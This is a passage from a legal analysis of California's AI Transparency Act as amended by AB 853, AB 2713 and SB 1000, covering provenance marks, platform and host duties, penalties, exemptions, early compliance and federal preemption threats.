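The total could be far higher if courts also count each item of content, which the Act neither requires nor rules out. For a platform that fails to show the data on 1,000 posts for 30 days, the possible sums are:

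| What counts as a violation | Number of violations | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each day | 30 | $150,000 |
| Each post | 1,000 | $5 million |
| Each post on each day | 30,000 | $150 million |

How violations are counted may depend on which duty the platform breaks. Failing to provide an interface looks like one continuing violation, so a daily count makes sense. Stripping provenance data happens file by file, which would give a prosecutor a better argument for counting each file.

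The daily rule does not name hosting platforms. A site that knowingly offered one unmarked model for 30 days might owe only $5,000, although officials could try to count every download as a violation. The omission was probably an oversight. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses, in its analysis of the final text, described violators of all the new provisions as subject to the Act's existing liability, with no special treatment for hosts. But a court may be reluctant to add hosts to a penalty clause that omits them.

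### Two pictures of a flood

Suppose a California town floods in March 2028 and two pictures of the flood appear on a large social media platform. One came from a popular AI image generator, the other from a phone model first produced that year. Both files carry signed C2PA data, and the generator has also added its own invisible watermark.

Under the Act as amended by AB 853, the AI image's latent disclosure contains the four items that SB 942 required. The platform detects the C2PA data, shows the name of the AI system and indicates that there is a signature. The viewer can also look up when the system made the image. The platform need not show the unique identifier if someone could reasonably link it to a particular user, because the right to inspect covers only system provenance data. The viewer still learns that the picture is synthetic without having to suspect it first or guess which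 company's detection tool to try.

This no longer works if the person who made the image posts a screenshot of it. The screenshot lacks the C2PA data. The watermark may survive, but the platform has no duty to look for it unless the watermark follows a widely adopted specification. The viewer would again have to guess which company's tool can read it. The process could also fail if the person used a generator below SB 942's user threshold, which had no duty to add marks, or posted the image on a forum too small to count as a large online platform.

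The platform shows that a capture device recorded the photograph and names the phone. The viewer can look up the time, but might not learn who took the picture or where. The mark also doesn't prove that there was a flood. If someone points the same phone at a screen displaying the AI image, the phone will correctly record that it took a photograph, and the platform will show that a capture device recorded it. Crowell warned that the Act could give people a "false sense of security" that sophisticated deceivers would exploit, and photographing a screen is an easy way to do that.

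A photograph may also lack a mark for innocent reasons. The owner may have turned off the camera's marking feature, or cropped the picture in an app that saves a new file without the mark. AB 853 places no duties on ordinary editing software.

Someone who wants to discredit the flood photograph can have an AI generator add its mark to an otherwise unchanged copy, a problem the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted. The platform has to name an AI system only if that system created or "substantially altered" the content, and here it did neither. But the platform can detect only the mark, so it would probably label the photograph as AI-made. If both pictures instead reach the platform as screenshots, it may show viewers nothing about where either came from.

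## What began in 2026, and how two later laws changed the Act

The Act's first duties took effect on 2 August 2026, when SB 942's marking and detection rules began to apply to makers of widely used AI generators. Legislators were already considering two bills to change these rules, SB 1000 and AB 2713. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), published on 3 August, advised companies to check on both bills before building their compliance programmes. Newsom signed them on 30 September.

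### What officials promised in August

At a news conference in Sacramento on 3 August, Becker compared provenance data to a "nutrition list" of the ingredients in a piece of content, Piedmont Exedra reported. Eddan Katz of Encypher, a start-up that helps verify digital content, said at the same event that under the law, software could now check for a record left by the AI tool instead of trying to detect AI in the content itself.

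According to KQED's *California Leads US With New AI Transparency Law*, Becker went further and said that anyone could put a file into a verifier, such as C2PA's, and determine whether it was AI-generated. That is true only if the generator added a mark the verifier can read and the mark survived. Becker's comments to other outlets were more modest, according to *California, European Union Enact Laws Requiring Embedded Data on AI-Generated Images* (Maxwell, 2026). He acknowledged that technology was advancing faster than regulation and described the law as a way to give people better tools.

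Senator Josh Becker's office also announced that people would be able to learn, "in many cases, who created" a piece of content. The promise was surprising because the Act barred detection tools from showing personal provenance data. A name inside a digital signature did not count as personal at the time, but SB 1000 soon removed that exception.

Stephen Sharp Queener, a Starling Lab researcher quoted by KQED, expected the platform duties, if enforced, to have "a larger effect on our information economy" than the duties that began in August. This seems right, since few people will open a verifier to check an ordinary post.

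### AB 2713: a piracy worry and a new platform section

AB 853 allowed platforms to meet their inspection duty by letting users download content with its provenance data attached. Groups representing copyright owners privately complained that this option would make piracy easier, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2713* (2026). No platform had to choose it, but one that streams music or films could have added a download button and cited state law as its reason.

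Wicks first proposed to make downloads "subject to any applicable federal copyright laws", which would have changed little because a state cannot override federal copyright law. In April she agreed to committee amendments that solved the problem more directly by letting users download the provenance data instead of the content. The data must be in a format that people cannot easily attach to unrelated content, which makes it harder to put a real photograph's data on a fake. Digital signatures already gave some protection against this.

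An earlier version of the bill would have raised the Act's penalty from $5,000 to $5,500 (CalMatters, 2026), but Wicks dropped the increase. The Assembly gave its final approval by 78 votes to 0 on 28 August. The signed text changed much more than the download option (GovBuddy, *AB 2713*, 2026).

| Subject | AB 853 | AB 2713 |
|---|---|---|
| Data platforms must detect | Embedded in or attached to content | Also data "otherwise associated with" content |
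| Interface | Discloses data that "reliably indicates" an AI or camera origin | "Reliably indicates" whether data or a signature identifies such an origin |
| Download option | The content with its data | The data alone |
| Personal information | Not mentioned | Platforms need not keep it, show it or let users download it |
| Ban on knowingly stripping data | Content uploaded to or distributed on the platform | Also content downloaded from it |

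The phrase "otherwise associated with" may be the most demanding change. It seems to cover a record stored elsewhere that can be found through a watermark or fingerprint, a method that TechInformed notes C2PA supports. Under AB 853, a platform could have argued that such a record was neither embedded in the file nor attached to it, but that argument no longer works. However, the new text does not specify how thoroughly a platform must search, and comparing every upload with databases of fingerprints would take far more work than reading metadata. A platform reluctant to do so would probably rely on a clause that frees it from acting on data that is not "compliant or interoperable with" a standards body's widely adopted specifications.

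AB 2713 also gives platforms less discretion over what the interface reports. Under AB 853, a platform could leave out data it considered unreliable. AB 2713 requires the interface to report reliably what the data identifies, even if the data is false. The interface will also show whether there is a digital signature, though many viewers may not know that a camera name without one proves little.

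Legislators added the limit on personal information after the April hearing. The May 2025 version of AB 853 would have forbidden platforms to keep such information, but this limit does not. It applies only to the duties to detect and show data, not to the ban on stripping it. A platform therefore need not display a photojournalist's name, but it may not knowingly remove a digital signature that contains the name.

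Extending the ban to downloads matters because fakes move between platforms. If one app strips the data when a user saves a video, the next app the user posts it to has nothing to read. Screen recordings still avoid the rule. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarised one of the new protections as "prohibiting the deletion of a digital watermark". That is too broad, because the ban applies only to large platforms and anyone else can still delete a mark.

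### SB 1000: every public generator

Becker wanted SB 1000 to correct AI companies' duties before those duties began, but on 10 August the bill was still waiting for a vote in the Assembly. As an urgency bill, it needed two-thirds support and took effect as soon as Newsom signed it. By then the original duties had applied for about two months.

The final text, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), ends any lawsuit filed before SB 1000 took effect if the revised Act allows the conduct that prompted it. For example, it would end such a suit against a company that did not offer visible labels in August. The text has no provision for suits filed later over conduct in the same two months. A court would probably reject those too, because it would be strange to dismiss only the cases officials filed promptly.

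TechNet had opposed SB 942, AB 3211 and AB 853. This time it took a "support if amended" position, as did CITED and Disability Rights California. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection recorded no opposition at its June hearing.

The largest change widened the definition of a covered provider to include anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California. A student whose image generator has 500 users must now meet the same marking requirements as Google. CITED welcomed this, arguing that all AI-generated content needed provenance data. The cost will fall most heavily on small developers, for whom penalties of $5,000 a day could be ruinous.

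SB 1000 lets a provider direct users to another organisation's tool instead of building its own, provided that the tool can read the provider's marks and meets the Act's other requirements. The Act now calls such tools "disclosure verification tools" instead of "AI detection tools". The new name is more accurate, because each tool only looks for a provider's own marks.

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) compares the old and new rules for these tools. Providers may now restrict access to prevent malicious use, which could help against people who repeatedly alter a fake and test it until the mark disappears. The tool may show personal information only if the person concerned has expressly agreed. Providers cannot require people to provide more personal information than the Act strictly requires to use the generator or the tool.

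### What the marks must now record

Providers no longer have to mark content if their system made only a "minor modification", which includes cropping, resizing, sharpening, adjusting colour and removing background noise from audio. CITED objected to this exception. A crop can remove the one person whose presence explains a scene, so even a technically minor edit can mislead. But AI now performs many routine corrections, and if every sharpened photograph carried an AI mark, viewers would learn very little from the marks.

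The mark must also state whether the system created or altered the content. This should help when someone runs a genuine photograph through an AI generator to make it look fake. A generator that makes only a minor change does not have to add a mark, but if it does, the mark should describe the picture as altered, which at least tells viewers that there was an earlier version.

SB 1000 also ended the duty to offer manifest disclosures. Becker argued that visible labels imply that labelled content is suspect and unlabelled content is authentic, when neither may be true. TechNet called manifest labelling "unfeasible". CITED wanted to keep the option because a visible label is the easiest way for people to learn where content came from.

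The loss is probably small, because the label was always optional and honest users can still write a caption. Becker's argument also applies to the platform duties he supported in AB 853. From January, platforms will name an AI system on some posts and perhaps show nothing on others, which could lead people to make the same mistake.

Becker's main technical reason for SB 1000 was that SB 942 let AI companies use marks that AB 853 did not require platforms to read. The bill therefore defines provenance data as information in a format that is "compliant, or interoperable with" a standards body's widely adopted specifications. It also requires latent disclosures to be compliant or interoperable with "widely recognized industry standards".

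This narrows the gap but may not close it, because the two tests still differ. A company could argue that its own watermark is a widely recognised industry standard even though no standards body has adopted it, and platforms would then have no duty to read that watermark. Companies that use C2PA's format avoid this problem, and the new wording gives others a stronger reason to use it.

### Licensees and exemptions

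SB 1000 replaced SB 942's rule on revoking licences with a process that gives a customer who has disabled the marks a chance to fix the problem.

1. The provider tells each licensee about its duties when it grants the licence.
2. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has modified the system so that it breaks the Act, the provider has 72 hours to end the licence or send a notice.
3. A licensee that receives a notice has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and must report which it did.
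4. If the licensee does neither or sends no report, the provider must inform the Attorney General.

Providers do not have to monitor their customers. TechNet complained in June that the bill made model developers police other companies. The final process partly addresses this by giving licensees direct duties. TechNet also wanted an exemption for systems supplied to businesses, which the final law does not include.

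The Act's entertainment exemption now covers only services that provide exclusively non-user-generated video games. It previously also covered television, streaming, films and "interactive experiences", a term CITED considered vague. The change matters most for entertainment companies that offer the public an AI generator. A streaming service that shows only studio films still seems to have no platform duties, because it is not a social media, file-sharing or messaging platform or a search engine.

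The exemption for assistive technology was harder to design. Disability Rights California pointed out that people with conditions such as ALS and cerebral palsy use AI voices in place of natural speech. Marking those voices could make a person's own words look synthetic and reveal that the speaker has a disability. The group suggested exempting audio-based assistive tools, but Becker feared that bad actors would exploit a full exemption.

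Until 1 January 2029, the final law exempts systems designed primarily as assistive technology. A provider that falsely claims this status owes $50,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. From 2029, these systems must add marks, and each mark must state whether the system is primarily assistive. Unless legislators change the rule before then, the marks will disclose what Disability Rights California wanted to keep private.

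### Consequences for model hosts and cameras

SB 1000 greatly increased the reach of AB 853's ban on hosting models that add no disclosures, although neither 2026 law amended the ban itself. SB 1000 removed the user threshold, so the marking duties apply to every publicly accessible system that makes images, video or audio. A model that anyone can download from a website is almost certainly publicly accessible.

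From 1 January 2027, a site such as Hugging Face will therefore have to consider small models as well as famous ones. Older models may be particularly difficult, because the Act has no exception for models published before it took effect and some of their makers will have stopped maintaining them. If a site knows that one of these models adds no marks, it may have to remove the model or block downloads from California. Modified copies raise a similar problem, because anyone who adapts a model and publishes the result has arguably produced a new system.

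Hosts have a possible defence, because SB 1000 still requires latent disclosures only where they are technically feasible. Users can disable a downloaded model's marking step, so a host could argue that no durable mark is feasible for a particular set of weights and that the marking section therefore requires none. Hosts should not count on this argument, because if courts accepted it broadly, it would exempt many of the models that people can most easily misuse.

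SB 1000 also rewrote the penalty section but did not add hosts to the list of businesses for which each day is a separate violation. Because legislators left hosts out again, a court would have more reason to treat the omission as deliberate.

The camera section changed less. It still requires latent disclosures from 2028, although SB 1000 deleted the Act's definition of "latent". Courts would probably give the word its ordinary meaning. The section covers devices made for sale in California, wherever they are made. KQED and Maxwell incorrectly reported that it covers only devices made in the state.

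Phone makers may have marking duties before the 2028 rules apply. If a phone's built-in editor uses generative AI to remove a person from a photograph, the phone's maker is a covered provider and must already mark the edited picture. The original photograph needs no mark until the 2028 rules apply, so until then the Act will do much more to identify edited phone pictures than to authenticate genuine ones.

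### Compliance and enforcement so far

Early evidence suggests that compliance is poor. Compliance Week reported on an analysis of several companies, including TikTok, in which seven had no dedicated public detection tool. Among the rest, only one company's detector correctly identified every image made by its own AI tool.

The seven missing tools may not all be violations, because since 30 September a company has been able to comply by directing users to another organisation's tool. The failures of the existing detectors are more worrying, because a company should find it easier to recognise its own marks than anyone else's. If generators add marks inconsistently, or the marks do not last, platforms will have less to show users in January even if they follow the law.

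Piedmont Exedra asked Meta and Google in August whether they were complying, and neither answered. Both also run platforms that must prepare for the January duties, and AB 2713 settled the wording of those duties only three months before they begin. Hosting sites had the same three months to adjust to the wider range of models.

As of early December 2026, no official appears to have sued anyone under the Act, and no company appears to have challenged it in court. The California Attorney General's Office has been pursuing other AI cases. It announced a subpoena to OpenAI over incidents involving the company's models, and said it was monitoring the industry's compliance with California laws more broadly (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November it sued OpenAI, alleging that the company endangered the public by developing and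 testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (*It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026), which is a separate issue from marking images.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The more serious legal threat to the Act may come from the federal government. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws that the administration considered too burdensome. *New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) explains that the order created a Justice Department task force to challenge such laws in court and gave the Commerce Department 90 days to identify "onerous" ones. The Commerce review had to focus on laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs or require disclosures that could violate the First Amendment.

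The Act requires companies to disclose information, so it could fall into the second group. Jenner & Block considered it uncertain whether the Commerce list would include laws on watermarking and provenance (*Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*). Other laws looked like more obvious targets. The final order mentioned only one state law, Colorado's AI Act, according to DLA Piper (2025), although a leaked draft had also criticised a California law on frontier AI.

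The Act also seems easier to defend in court than two 2024 California laws on election deepfakes. One required large platforms to remove or label certain content before elections, and the other prohibited people from distributing certain deceptive election material. Legal challenges have blocked enforcement of both. The Act mostly requires companies to pass on simple facts, such as which system made a picture, and does not make anyone take content down. US courts have generally given states more freedom to require factual disclosures than to restrict speech.

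Another part of the order threatens the Act more directly. It instructs the Federal Communications Commission to start considering a federal AI transparency standard that would override state transparency laws, according to LawAI. The commission regulates communications, and its power to override a state law on image generators and cameras is doubtful. The order also threatens to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the Commerce list. California still extended the Act in September. While Newsom was considering that month's bills, leading AI executives met Trump and endorsed industry self-regulation, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026).

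Congress has clearer power to override state laws, but two attempts failed in 2025, as LAist's *Why Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard* recounts. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would override some state AI laws for three years, published in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would apply to state laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

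Congress had not passed the draft by early December. If it did, AI companies could argue that requiring them to build marks into their systems regulates development, while California could reply that the Act regulates what those systems produce for the public. The duties that AB 853 added for platforms and cameras would be much safer from that argument, because they do not regulate how anyone develops an AI model.
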